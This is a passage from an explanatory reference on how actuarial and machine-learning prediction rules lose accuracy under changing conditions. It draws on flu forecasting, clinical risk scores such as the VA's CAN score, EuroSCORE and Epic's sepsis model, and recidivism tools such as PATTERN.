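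All of these studies tested the weights on cases from the same population. They show that equal weights avoid the errors that come from fitting a small sample, but they don't show what happens when a rule is applied to a different population.

### The two conditions

Equal weighting works only if the user knows the direction of each predictor. In the MMPI task, for example, higher schizophrenia and paranoia scores make psychosis more likely and a higher depression score makes it less likely, so the depression score has to be subtracted.

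The predictors also must not be strongly negatively correlated. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, considers a case in which the first of two predictors should count three times as much as the second. If the predictors are uncorrelated, an equal-weight score has a correlation of .89 with the correct score. If their correlation is −.93, the equal-weight score captures only 12.4% of the variance in the correct one. People who are high on one predictor are then nearly always low on the other, so adding the two cancels out most of the differences between people.

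Selection can create a negative correlation like this. Test scores and grades tend to rise together among all applicants to a graduate school. But among those admitted, students with low test scores often got in because of high grades, and students with low grades because of high test scores. A rule that suits the applicants may therefore work badly on the students who enroll, even if each score means the same thing in both groups.

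### What equal weights protect against

Dawes gives a formula for the accuracy of equal weights that helps explain what a new population can change. Suppose a rule adds up M standardized predictors, and r₁ to r_M are their separate correlations with the outcome. The correlation of the total with the outcome is

(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_M) / √(M + M(M − 1)r̄)

where r̄ is the average correlation between the predictors. Only the sum of the predictors' correlations with the outcome matters, so one predictor can become less important and another more important without affecting the total's accuracy. A fitted rule has no such protection because it has bet on a particular division of importance.

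Suppose predictors A and B are uncorrelated with each other and correlate .50 and .10 with the outcome in the original population. The best fitted rule then gives A five times the weight of B. The table shows how that rule and an equal-weight rule would do in several new populations.

| Population | A and B's correlations with outcome | Fitted rule | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | .50 and .10 | .51 | .42 |
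| A and B become equally important | .30 and .30 | .35 | .42 |
| A becomes even more important | .60 and .00 | .59 | .42 |
| B reverses direction | .50 and −.10 | .47 | .28 |
| A reverses direction | −.50 and .10 | −.47 | −.28 |

Equal weights predict better than the fitted rule only after a fairly large shift in importance from A to B. If the sum of the two correlations stays at .60, the fitted rule predicts better until A's correlation falls below about .39. In practice the fitted rule's lead would be smaller from the start, because a statistician has to estimate its weights from a limited sample.

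The equal-weight rule and the fitted rule both lose accuracy when a predictor reverses direction. If the weaker predictor reverses, the equal-weight rule loses more because it gives that predictor more weight. If the stronger one reverses, both rules rank people in roughly the wrong order, and the fitted rule's ranking is more consistently wrong.

Equal weights do not protect against a changed base rate. An equal-weight total is not a probability, so to get one, somebody has to look up how often people with each total had the outcome in the past. If the outcome becomes half as common, those rates may be about twice as high as they should be, even though the ranking of people is as good as before. The error does no harm if the aim is only to choose the best candidates from a group, as in many of the social decisions Dawes discusses.

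The meaning of a variable can also change. Suppose a rule counts a person's previous arrests, and the police in one city start recording warnings as arrests. People in that city will get higher totals than people elsewhere who behaved the same way. Changing the weights cannot fully correct this, because the same total now represents different conduct in different places.

### When a learned pattern carries over

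A flexible model, such as a decision tree or a large language model, can learn patterns that a linear model misses, including curves, thresholds and interactions between predictors. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) works out when learning these patterns helps or hurts in a new setting. Its linear model has fitted weights, so the result is about the value of leaving out nonlinear patterns rather than of weighting predictors equally.

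Their Proposition 1 compares an old setting, s, with a new one, t. It assumes that the predictors have the same distribution in both, which rules out covariate shift. In each setting, the best possible prediction is the sum of a linear part, which is the same in both settings, and a nonlinear part, g, which may differ. The nonlinear part contains no linear trend, and the remaining error averages zero among people with the same predictor values. Both models have learned the old setting as well as their form allows. The linear model uses only the shared linear part, while the flexible model adds the old nonlinear part, gₛ.

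In the new setting, the linear model misses the whole of the new nonlinear part, gₜ, and the flexible model misses the difference between gₜ and gₛ. Squaring and averaging these errors, and subtracting the linear model's from the flexible model's, gives

‖gₛ‖² − 2⟨gₛ, gₜ⟩ = ‖gₛ‖² × (1 − 2A)

Here ‖gₛ‖² is the average squared size of the old pattern, and ⟨gₛ, gₜ⟩ is the average product of the old and new patterns. A is the second quantity divided by the first, and measures how much of the old pattern carries over. The flexible model is more accurate if A is above one half, the linear model if A is below one half, and they tie at one half. A is negative if the pattern reverses and can exceed 1 if the pattern becomes stronger, so it is not a true proportion.

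Suppose a pattern in the old population raises the outcome by .2 for half of the cases and lowers it by .2 for the other half. If only 25% of this effect carries over to the new population, the effect there is .05 in each direction. The linear model, which ignores the pattern, is wrong by .05. The flexible model still predicts an effect of .2 and is wrong by .15, so its mean squared error is .02 higher. If 80% carries over, the effect is .16 in each direction. The linear model is wrong by .16 and the flexible model by .04, so the flexible model's mean squared error is .024 lower.

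Real models learn from limited data, and a flexible model usually has more to estimate. If estimation error adds .01 more to the flexible model's mean squared error than to the linear model's, the pattern in this example must carry over by more than 62.5%, instead of 50%, for the flexible model to be better. This calculation also assumes that the estimation errors are unrelated to how the pattern changed, which Lin and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption.

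They suggest that patterns often fail to carry over because recorded data stand in for something that nobody recorded. For example, an unusual combination of test results might identify the patients of one specialist clinic, who are sicker than their results suggest. At a hospital without such a clinic, the same combination would mean something else. But the linear part of a relation can change too, in which case the linear model is also wrong and Proposition 1 no longer applies. The exact threshold of one half holds only for numerical predictions scored by squared error.

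### One data point against Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is a well-known case of a complex model failing as conditions changed. It used Google searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits related to flu. Its engineers chose 45 variables from 50 million search queries and trained the model on data from 2003 to 2007. In its first test, on data from 2007 and 2008, its estimates had an average correlation of .97 with official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It then missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009. Google updated the model that year, using about 160 variables, but between August 2011 and September 2013 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. Google shut it down in 2015.

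Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared Google Flu Trends with a simple rule, which predicts that this week's share of flu-related visits will equal the share in the CDC's latest weekly report. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was wrong by an average of 0.20 percentage points and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. The CDC later revises its reports, so the researchers repeated the test with the initial figures that a forecaster would have had at the time. The errors rose to 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for Google Flu Trends.

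The researchers say Google's model underestimated a flu that spread in summer because Google had trained it on years when flu peaked in winter. They also say news coverage prompted people to search for flu, which made searches a less reliable sign of illness. The one-number rule avoided both problems because it used neither searches nor data from earlier seasons.

It is less clear that the rule won because it was simple. Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, argues that a forecast's success depends on how quickly it adapts. If the average level of flu suddenly changes, a model built around the old average will keep making the same error until somebody updates it. The one-number rule makes that error only once, because its next forecast starts from the new level.

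Two other results from the flu study support Castle. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also predicted each week's figure from the same week a year earlier. That rule is just as simple, but its average error was 0.73 points, nearly twice Google's. A regression that used the CDC's latest figure, with its weights re-estimated every week, did about as well as the one-number rule. Using last week's outcome seems to have mattered more than avoiding fitted weights.

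This kind of adaptation requires quick results. The CDC publishes flu figures within a week, but results on reoffending take far longer. The rule also lags behind any steady trend. If flu visits doubled every week, its forecast would always be half the true figure. Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested versions that project the latest trend forward, but these reduced the average error only slightly (*Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, 2022).

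### Where flexible models do better

Simple forecasting methods have also tended to do better in wider comparisons, but not always. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite a review of 97 comparisons in which complex methods had 27% more error on average than simple ones. Castle points to the M4 competition, which tested 61 methods on 100,000 data series. The winner was a complex method that combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, a technique that gives recent data the most weight. It was both flexible and quick to adapt, so a complex model can also keep up with events.

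Both sides expect flexible models to do well when patterns are stable. Katsikopoulos and colleagues note that the great successes of complex AI models have come in games with fixed rules, such as chess and Go, and in fairly stable tasks, such as recognizing faces. They also cite a finding that economists' forecasts were more accurate than simple rules for steady quantities such as government spending, but less accurate for volatile ones such as interest rates. In Proposition 1's terms, A is close to 1 in a stable task, so a linear model would lose accuracy and gain nothing in return.

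A flexible model can also learn which patterns are stable if its training data come from many hospitals, periods or populations. A developer with data from only one hospital can't tell which patterns are stable by testing the model on a random held-out sample of its records. In the worked example, the flexible model's mean squared error at the original hospital is .04 lower than the linear model's, whether 25% or 80% of the pattern would carry over elsewhere. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend testing the model on a whole hospital or period excluded from training.

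## How clinical risk scores lose accuracy after deployment

A clinical risk score is an actuarial rule that uses a patient's record to estimate the probability of an event such as death, sepsis or a hospital stay. Hospitals often leave the formula unchanged for years while they keep recording what happens to patients. Researchers can therefore test the score on a later period, as Lin and colleagues recommend, by comparing its predictions with the recorded outcomes.

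A clinical risk score is usually somewhat out of date when it is first used. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, point out that if an outcome becomes steadily more common during five years of data collection, a model fitted to all five years reflects how common the outcome was in the middle of the period, not at the end. The model can become more outdated in the time it takes to put it into use.

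### How patients, care and records change

The simplest cause is a change in which patients get a score. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, followed a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that estimates the risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days. In a typical month of the first year, one in 19 flagged patients was a true case. In February 2021 the hospital extended the model to a much broader group of patients, and the figure became one in 136. The model did almost as well as before on the kinds of patient it had already been scoring, at one in 22, but the risk for flagged patients overall had fallen from about 5% to less than 1%.

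New patients can also be harder to rank by risk. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of 104 cardiovascular models on data from clinical trials. The median AUC was .76 in the original data and .64 in the trials. Patients in a trial tend to resemble one another, and the median rose to .68 after the researchers adjusted for this. About a third of the loss therefore came from the similarity of the patients rather than from faults in the models. Doctors would probably have found these patients harder to tell apart too, but the test did not include doctors.

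Concept shift can occur when better treatment lowers the risk of patients whose records look the same as before. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of several models for predicting acute kidney injury. Researchers built them on 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on admissions up to 2012. The injury rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. The AUC stayed near .75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk, whether it was a simple regression or a neural network.

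A Polish study separates errors in a model's weights from errors in the overall level of risk it predicts. In *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026) analyzed 25,344 admissions to 34 intensive care units between 2010 and 2020. Of the 48 patient characteristics they tested, 22 had an association with death that changed over time. High blood pressure, for instance, was associated with slightly lower odds of death at first and slightly higher odds later, while the share of patients with that diagnosis on record rose from 37.5% to 61.1%. Only six of the changes remained after the researchers adjusted for both the patients' other characteristics and which units were supplying data.

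Liberski and colleagues then fitted a model to the earlier admissions and applied it to the latest fifth. Its AUC there was .795, no worse than in the data used to fit it. In the four such tests they ran, the calibration slope stayed between .99 and 1.19, so the weights still suited the new patients reasonably well. But the model's base rate was already out of date. It predicted that 44.4% of the latest patients would die, and 40.5% did.

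Accuracy also depends on how hospitals collect data. One deep-learning model in Van Calster and colleagues' review detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of .78. When researchers compared only patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, the AUC fell to .67. When they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to .52, barely above chance. Much of the model's apparent accuracy had come from hospital routine, which a new scanner or ordering system could change abruptly. Predictions can also get worse when measurement becomes more careful, because the developers fitted the weights to less careful measurements.

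This variation often comes from clinicians. In a study of ovarian tumors, the share of patients recorded as using hormone therapy ranged from about 0% to 20% depending on which clinician examined them, partly because the clinicians disagreed about what counted. A score that uses such an item can lose accuracy when the staff change, even if the patient population stays the same.

### The Veterans Health Administration score

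The largest study of a score in use examined the Care Assessment Needs score of the US Veterans Health Administration, the country's biggest health system. The score is a logistic regression, fitted to 2016 records, that estimates a veteran's chance of entering a hospital or dying within 90 days. The health system began using it in January 2019. Staff see a percentile from 0 to 99, and several programs treat veterans at 90 or above as high-risk.

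In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the risk score for every veteran in primary care each December from 2016 to 2020 and compared it with outcomes over the next 90 days. They had 27.8 million observations on 7.2 million people. They found no significant drift between the 2016 and 2018 scores. By the 2020 scores, which were compared with outcomes in early 2021, the positive predictive value (the share of flagged people who go on to have the event) had fallen from 18.3% to 14.3%. They estimated that this change produced 18,288 more false positives.

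The table combines the published yearly rates. The third column is the share of all events that happened to flagged veterans.

| Score from December | Veterans with an event | Events among flagged veterans | Positive predictive value | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.76% | 48% | 18.3% | 3.7% |
| 2017 | 3.88% | 48% | 18.7% | 3.8% |
| 2018 | 3.89% | 47% | 18.4% | 3.9% |
| 2019 | 3.13% | 50% | 15.7% | 3.9% |
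| 2020 | 2.97% | 48% | 14.3% | 3.7% |

These figures make it possible to work out how much of the fall came simply from there being fewer events. The calculation is this reference's own. Because the high-risk group is always about a tenth of veterans,

positive predictive value = (share of events among flagged veterans × event rate) / share of veterans flagged

In 2016 the flagged tenth of veterans accounted for 48.4% of events. If that share had stayed the same while the event rate fell to 2.97%, the predictive value would have been .484 × .0297 / .0999, or 14.4%. Fewer events explain nearly all of the fall in predictive value. They also explain roughly 17,000 of the 18,288 extra false positives, because a group of fixed size must contain more people without an event when events become rarer. The drop in events also raised the share of unflagged veterans who had no event, from 97.8% to 98.3%.

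The fall still matters to the programs that use the score. By the end, staff had to contact about seven flagged veterans to reach one who would have an event, compared with five or six at the start. The health system also tracks how many high-risk veterans receive a palliative care visit. Among those who received one, the share who were false positives rose from 61.2% for the 2018 scores to 69.1% for the 2020 scores, so the measure reflected care for seriously ill people less accurately.

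The score's probabilities went out of date. The average predicted risk was 3.7% in both 2016 and 2020, but the actual event rate fell by a fifth, so by 2020 the score overestimated risk by about a quarter. If veterans had simply become healthier in ways that the records capture, the average predicted risk would have fallen too, so the gap suggests concept shift, at least on average. Kolla and colleagues found that the AUC remained stable and that the predictions were least accurate for the veterans at highest predicted risk.

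The researchers link the drift mainly to the pandemic, but the timing fits only partly. Events fell most for the December 2019 scores, and even the 90 days after a late-December score end in late March. The United States declared a national emergency over COVID-19 on March 13, 2020, so most of that period was over before hospital care was disrupted. The researchers also mention better data and new diagnostic criteria as reasons an event rate can change.

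Nineteen of the score's inputs had shifted noticeably, including office visits, telehealth use and several laboratory and vital-sign measurements. To test whether these shifts caused the drift, Kolla and colleagues retrained the model on the 2016 data, first without all nineteen inputs and then without one type at a time. Neither approach reduced the drift. They also retrained the full model on data from 2018 and 2019, but the article's main text gives no results for that version.

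Retraining probably could not easily have restored the old predictive value of 18%. With events at 2.97%, the flagged tenth of patients would have had to include 61% of all events, up from 48%. Recalibration would not have helped either, because it corrects the probabilities but normally keeps patients in the same order, so the same people would remain in the top tenth.

Retraining can achieve more when a model's ranking of patients has itself become worse. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* reports that the AUC of a model predicting which children will need admission fell from .852 in 2019 to .799 in 2024 when the model was left unchanged. Its calibration error nearly quadrupled, from 2.73 to 10.6. With weekly retraining, the AUC in 2024 was .838 and the calibration error was 1.78. Monthly retraining did about as well.

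Kolla and colleagues did not measure clinicians' predictions, so their study cannot show whether clinicians would have done better. Clinicians asked to name the 10% of their patients at highest risk would also have had fewer events to predict. If they had identified 48% of the events in both years, as the score did, the predictive value of their list would have fallen just as far. Clinicians free to choose how many patients to list might have listed fewer as admissions fell, but a program could do the same by raising the score's cutoff.

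### Four systems in one organization

The veterans' score lost accuracy mainly because outcomes changed. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) describes four AI systems that deteriorated while outcome rates barely changed. One large healthcare organization used all four routinely and did not alter the models or their thresholds during the 18 to 24 months of observation. System A predicts transfer to intensive care, B predicts sepsis, C supports diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and D uses scans to predict a bad outcome within 30 days.

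The table compares each system's results in validation before deployment with its first six months of use and the period after that.

| System | AUC: validation | First 6 months | Later | Slope: validation | First 6 months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .82 | .81 | .78 | 1.01 | .88 | .71 |
| B | .80 | .79 | .75 | .99 | .86 | .69 |
| C | .84 | .83 | .82 | 1.02 | .93 | .85 |
| D | .86 | .83 | .79 | 1.03 | .95 | .89 |

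Calibration worsened before AUC did, most clearly in systems A and B. In the first six months, their AUCs were within the margin of error of the validation results, but their calibration slopes had already fallen by .13. System A's later slope of .71 means that when it rated one patient's odds of intensive care as ten times another's, the real ratio was only about five. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have noticed the problem late. System D fits the pattern less well because its AUC fell the most and its slope fell the least.

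Kopanitsa then compared the decline in calibration with two kinds of warning signal. Population signals included patients' demographics and the outcome rate. Workflow signals included the share of inputs missing when a model made a prediction, and how late the data arrived. A regression related each signal to the calibration slope. Its coefficients are on a common scale, and more negative values mean a stronger link to decline. The coefficients ranged from −.21 to −.42 across the four systems for missing inputs, and from −.03 to −.06 for demographics. In the pooled analyses, workflow signals explained an additional 21% to 28% of the variation in calibration, compared with 5% to 7% for population signals.

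The inputs most often missing in systems A and B were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and forms that staff had not yet completed. Such a model's risk estimate for a patient can rise or fall depending on how quickly a nurse files a note. Missing inputs can be detected immediately, whereas a confirmed diagnosis for system C took two to eight weeks.

The finding about workflow may not apply widely. It comes from a single organization, and Kopanitsa anonymized the systems, so other researchers cannot check the results against what is known about each product. Each system has only 18 to 24 monthly data points, and two measures that both worsen over time will tend to correlate whether or not one causes the other. The outcome rate also hardly varied, so population signals had little chance to matter. System A's rate stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%, while the rate among veterans fell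 by a fifth.

Davis and colleagues note that a model can lose accuracy just by moving from research data to live records, where some information arrives after the prediction. Part of the gap may therefore come from this move rather than from decay. That would explain some of the early drop, but not why calibration kept getting worse after six months.

Kopanitsa did not measure clinicians' accuracy or their trust in the systems. The closest substitute is the log of how often staff acknowledged or overrode alerts in systems A and B. These rates had almost no relation to calibration (coefficients of −.07 and −.06, not statistically distinguishable from zero). Because the log records responses to alerts rather than forecasts, we can't tell from it whether the staff's own judgment stayed accurate.

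### Older scores and their replacements

EuroSCORE, a European score from 1999 that predicts death after heart surgery, is the classic case of a score whose calibration worsened while it continued to rank patients well by risk. Van Calster and colleagues summarize its record in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001, 4.1% of patients died in the hospital and the average prediction was 5.6%. By 2011, only 2.8% died, but the average prediction had risen to 7.6%. Patients were older and more had recently had a heart attack, which raised their scores, while better surgery and aftercare lowered their actual risk. The AUC, which measures how well the score ranks patients, varied between .79 and .85 with no steady decline.

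Comparing the outdated score with a noisy judge gives a rough idea of how accurate a surgeon would have had to be to beat it. In 2011 the score's average prediction was 4.8 percentage points too high, so its excess Brier loss was at least .048², or .0023. A surgeon whose forecasts were right on average but contained no extra information would have had the same excess loss if those forecasts varied by 4.8 points among similar patients. In 2001 the equivalent figure was 1.5 points. Both figures are minimums, because larger-than-average errors for some patients would add to the score's loss. The score had become easier to beat by 2011, but the published figures include no forecasts by surgeons, so we can't tell whether surgeons would have beaten it.

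Its replacement, EuroSCORE II, arrived about 13 years after the original. *Prospective validation of the EuroSCORE II risk model* compared the two scores on 2,296 patients at a Dutch hospital between 2012 and 2014, of whom 2.4% died. The later, logistic form of the old score gave a median predicted death rate of 10.7%. EuroSCORE II gave 1.6%, which was much closer to the actual rate but too low. EuroSCORE II is still widely used. European guidelines recommended it when *Is EuroSCORE II still a reliable predictor for cardiac surgery mortality* was published, and that study found an AUC of .834 among patients in Milan from 2016 to 2022. Researchers are still adjusting the score, and *Refitting EuroSCORE II for 120-day mortality after coronary artery bypass grafting* (2026) presents a version for bypass surgery that is better calibrated than the standard EuroSCORE II.

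Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported an AUC of .76 to .83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled independent tests on 922,754 cases and found an AUC of .65. The gap mainly reflects worse performance in other hospitals than in Epic's tests, rather than gradual decay. One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, although a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection.

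Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 visits to four US health systems. The new version had AUCs between .82 and .92, and the old one between .65 and .84. Even the tuned version needed local checking, because to detect 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed an alert threshold of 14 out of 100 and another needed 37. At those thresholds, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organizations were still using the original version.

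Wong and colleagues also compared the model with clinicians, which few such studies do. They repeated the analysis using only predictions made before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, which are signs that the clinician suspected sepsis. The new version's AUC fell slightly, to between .80 and .90. In the cases the model detected, its score typically crossed the alert threshold 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinician acted, depending on the health system. But the study's definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, so it excluded cases that clinicians missed entirely. The study also measured how early clinicians acted, not how accurately they predicted sepsis, and it did not follow them through a change in conditions.

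In cardiovascular medicine, changes in treatment make it hard to tell whether a risk score is wrong. The Pooled Cohort Equations estimate a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack, a stroke or death from coronary disease. US doctors have used them to decide who should consider a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. In *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2025) tested these equations and PREVENT, a newer set from the American Heart Association, on 193,885 people in California who were not taking statins in 2013, following them for ten years. The two sets ranked people by risk almost equally well, with AUC-type statistics of .725 and .723.

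The old equations predicted an average risk of 16.8% for people they rated at 10% or higher, but only 8.0% of those people had an event. However, nearly half of everyone in the study filled a statin prescription during the ten years. Among high-risk people who never did, 13.3% had an event, much closer to the prediction. PREVENT's predictions were accurate for the whole population but too low for people who went without statins. In the group for which it predicted an average risk of 8.6%, 13.5% had an event.

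Which score is more accurate therefore depends on the question. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin needs to know the patient's risk without one, and Lee and colleagues found the old equations more accurate for that. Their method probably exaggerates the difference, though, because it counted anyone who had a heart attack before filling a first statin prescription as never having taken statins. This raises the event rate in the untreated group. Lee and colleagues did not ask doctors for their own risk estimates.

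The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* replaced the 2018 guideline in March 2026. According to *The 2026 ACC/AHA Dyslipidemia Guideline*, the new guideline uses PREVENT instead of the old equations for adults aged 30 to 79 without known cardiovascular disease, and it lowers the threshold for high ten-year risk from 20% to 10%. PREVENT will also need checking in other countries. *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* found that the old equations overestimated risk by 34.9% among men and 15.1% among women in a Chinese population, and cautions that PREVENT may underestimate risk in many present-day groups.

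### Whether any score is ever finally validated

Van Calster and colleagues conclude that prediction models are "never truly validated" because patients and methods of measurement differ between places and change over time. A successful test therefore shows only that a model worked in one setting during one period, and even dozens of good results in different hospitals would not guarantee a good result in the next.

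A risk model's accuracy can vary widely between groups of patients. Researchers tested a model of death from COVID-19 on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. On average, 65 patients died for every 100 deaths the model predicted. For a new group of patients, the researchers' 95% prediction interval ran from 23 to 189 deaths per 100 predicted. A hospital that adopted the model without testing it locally could not have known whether the predictions would be far too high or far too low.

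Some scores can stay roughly accurate for years. Davis and colleagues also followed LACE+, a readmission score developed in Ontario, after Vanderbilt had recalibrated it for its own patients. Between January 2018 and March 2022, the number of readmissions stayed roughly in line with the predictions, apart from a possible decline in the last year. A stable average can hide errors among the patients at highest risk, but the average for LACE+ held steady over the same period in which the veterans' score drifted.

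The argument does not favor clinicians either, because their accuracy also varies. Van Calster and colleagues describe eight radiologists who judged from the same 100 liver scans whether a cancer had spread into small blood vessels. Their AUCs ranged from .60 to .74. A hospital that tested only its best radiologist would have learned little about the others, and a test in one year would not have shown how accurate any of them would be after a change of scanner. Hospitals can at least use the records they already keep to calculate how far a score has drifted. To do the same for clinicians, they would have to ask for probability estimates and record them before the outcomes were known.

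## What revalidation of recidivism tools shows

A recidivism tool is a rule that estimates the chance that someone will be arrested, convicted or imprisoned again. Revalidating it means measuring its accuracy again on a newer or different population. Prison systems, like hospitals, can do this because they record what happens to people after a prediction. The results so far resemble those for clinical risk scores: tools often still rank people about as well as before, but the probabilities they give can become badly wrong.

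### Burgess's parole score

Parole prediction supplied some of the oldest evidence for statistical rules. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men released on parole in Illinois. He listed 21 facts about each man, such as age, offense and previous record, and counted how many were favorable. Prison psychiatrists also judged the men's prospects. According to Grove and Meehl, the psychiatrists were slightly more accurate than the count at predicting who would succeed, but much less accurate at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while the count made a prediction for every man.

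Burgess's score counted every fact equally, so it could become less accurate if a fact changed from favorable to unfavorable or if the overall reoffending rate changed. Both changes appeared in a recent study of young people in Chicago.

### Two generations in Chicago

Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023), in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, tested whether models built on an older group could predict who in a younger group would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24. They used data on 1,057 people from a long-running study that began in the mid-1990s with a representative sample of Chicago children. The older group was born between 1979 and 1988, and the younger group in the mid-1990s.

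The simple model was a logistic regression with six well-known risk factors: sex, race, self-control, family poverty, and the marital status and immigrant generation of the person's caregiver. The full model had 35 predictors and used the lasso, a method that shrinks weights to avoid fitting chance patterns. The researchers trained both models on the older group, then applied them to each group.

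| Model | AUC, older group | AUC, younger group | Slope, older group | Slope, younger group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | .726 | .669 | .97 | .53 |
| Full | .730 | .712 | .99 | .64 |

Montana and colleagues forced the regression line through zero, so these slopes, unlike the calibration slopes of the clinical scores, are roughly the ratio of actual to predicted arrests. The simple model's slope was .53, so people for whom it predicted a 40% chance of arrest had about a 21% chance. Its predictions were 89% too high (1/.53 = 1.89), and the full model's, with a slope of .64, were 56% too high (1/.64 = 1.56).

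The full model's AUC fell by only .018. Someone who monitored only the AUC would have had little reason to stop using the model, even though its predictions were more than 1.5 times as high as they should have been.

Arrests had become much less common. Robert Sampson, one of the researchers, writes in the policy magazine Vital City that by age 20, people born in the mid-1990s had been arrested at half the rate of those born in the early to mid-1980s. Drug arrests in Chicago fell by 90% between 1995 and 2020, but changes in drug policing do not explain the models' errors, because Montana and colleagues got nearly identical results when they left drug arrests out.

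### Why correcting the overall rate was not enough

The obvious repair is to lower everyone's predicted risk until the average is right. In a logistic regression, this means lowering the intercept, the constant that sets the overall level of risk. To test this, Montana and colleagues fitted the simple model separately to each group. The table shows some of the results. Factors with positive weights raise the predicted odds of arrest, and those with negative weights lower them.

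| Term | Older group | Younger group | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −0.77 | −1.70 | below .001 |
| Male | 0.65 | 0.62 | .84 |
| Low self-control | 0.30 | 0.33 | .88 |
| Family poverty | 0.21 | −0.11 | .07 |
| Single caregiver | 0.16 | 0.68 | .007 |
| First-generation immigrant caregiver | −0.50 | 0.45 | .001 |

If nothing else had changed, the fall in the intercept would have cut everyone's odds of arrest by about 60%. The weights for sex and self-control hardly changed, but having a first-generation immigrant caregiver went from a sign of lower risk to a sign of higher risk. A model with only its intercept corrected would still treat it as a sign of lower risk, as would an equal-weight score based on the older group.

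The individual weights are uncertain because the sample is small and the researchers found that different weights shifted in different versions of the model. The change for family poverty could easily be due to chance. The evidence that some weights changed is stronger than the evidence that any particular one did.

To see how much the outdated weights affected the ranking of the younger group, Montana and colleagues ranked its members twice, once with a model trained on the older group and once with a model trained on the younger group. On average across eight versions of the test, only 53% of the people in the riskiest quarter of one ranking were also in the riskiest quarter of the other. With two random rankings, the overlap would be 25%.

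They attribute the disagreement to social change because different types of model trained on the older group agreed much more closely, with 65% to 98% overlap in the people they ranked in the riskiest quarter. However, those models were all trained on the same people. Two models trained on different small samples from a single generation would also disagree somewhat, so part of the disagreement may be sampling error.

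The overprediction itself is harder to explain away. It appeared in all three racial and ethnic groups the researchers examined, with slopes from .45 to .60 for the simple model. It also appeared among people with very low self-control. When the researchers added arrests at ages 17 and 18 as a predictor and forecast arrests from ages 19 to 24, the slopes improved to .60 and .74. Even the better of these models predicted about 35% too many arrests.

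The study tested predictions of arrest in a general sample of young people, whereas a parole board needs to predict reoffending among people who already have a conviction. Arrests also depend on both policing and behavior, and an earlier analysis of the same data found that the two contributed about equally to the difference between the generations. Montana and colleagues recommend repeating the test on people with criminal records.

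They did not test human forecasters, and they point out that judges may make the same mistake. Whether a judge would do better than the model depends on how much of the decline the judge noticed. For the people with a predicted risk of 40% and an actual risk of about 21%, the model's excess Brier loss, the part that comes from being out of date, is about .035. Suppose a judge's forecasts for these people have a standard deviation of .15 and contain no extra information. If the judge still predicts 40% on average, the judge's excess loss is .058, worse than the model's. If the judge has noticed half of the decline, the excess loss is .031, slightly better than the model's.

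### A federal tool with a yearly review

The First Step Act of 2018 required the US Department of Justice to create a risk assessment system for federal prisoners and to review and validate it every year. The resulting tool, PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), adds up points for 15 factors, including age, criminal history and misconduct in prison.

PATTERN has two scales for men and two for women. In each pair, one scale predicts general recidivism, meaning any new arrest or return to federal prison within three years, apart from minor traffic offenses, and the other predicts arrest for a violent offense. Each scale assigns points that place the prisoner in a minimum, low, medium or high risk category. Eligible prisoners who stay in the minimum or low category on both scales can earn 15 days of credit toward early release for every 30 days, instead of the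 usual 10.

The latest review, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), covers 40,293 people who left federal prison in fiscal 2019. The table compares its results with those of the *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), the *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) and the *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023).

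| Version | People tested | Range of AUCs |
|---|---|---|
| Original (2019) | Released in fiscal 2014–2015 | .77 to .80 |
| 1.2 (2020) | Released in fiscal 2014–2015 | .77 to .79 |
| 1.3 (2021) | Original validation sample and later releases | .75 to .79 |
| 1.3 | Released in fiscal 2018 | .76 to .78 |
| 1.3 | Released in fiscal 2019 | .745 to .776 |

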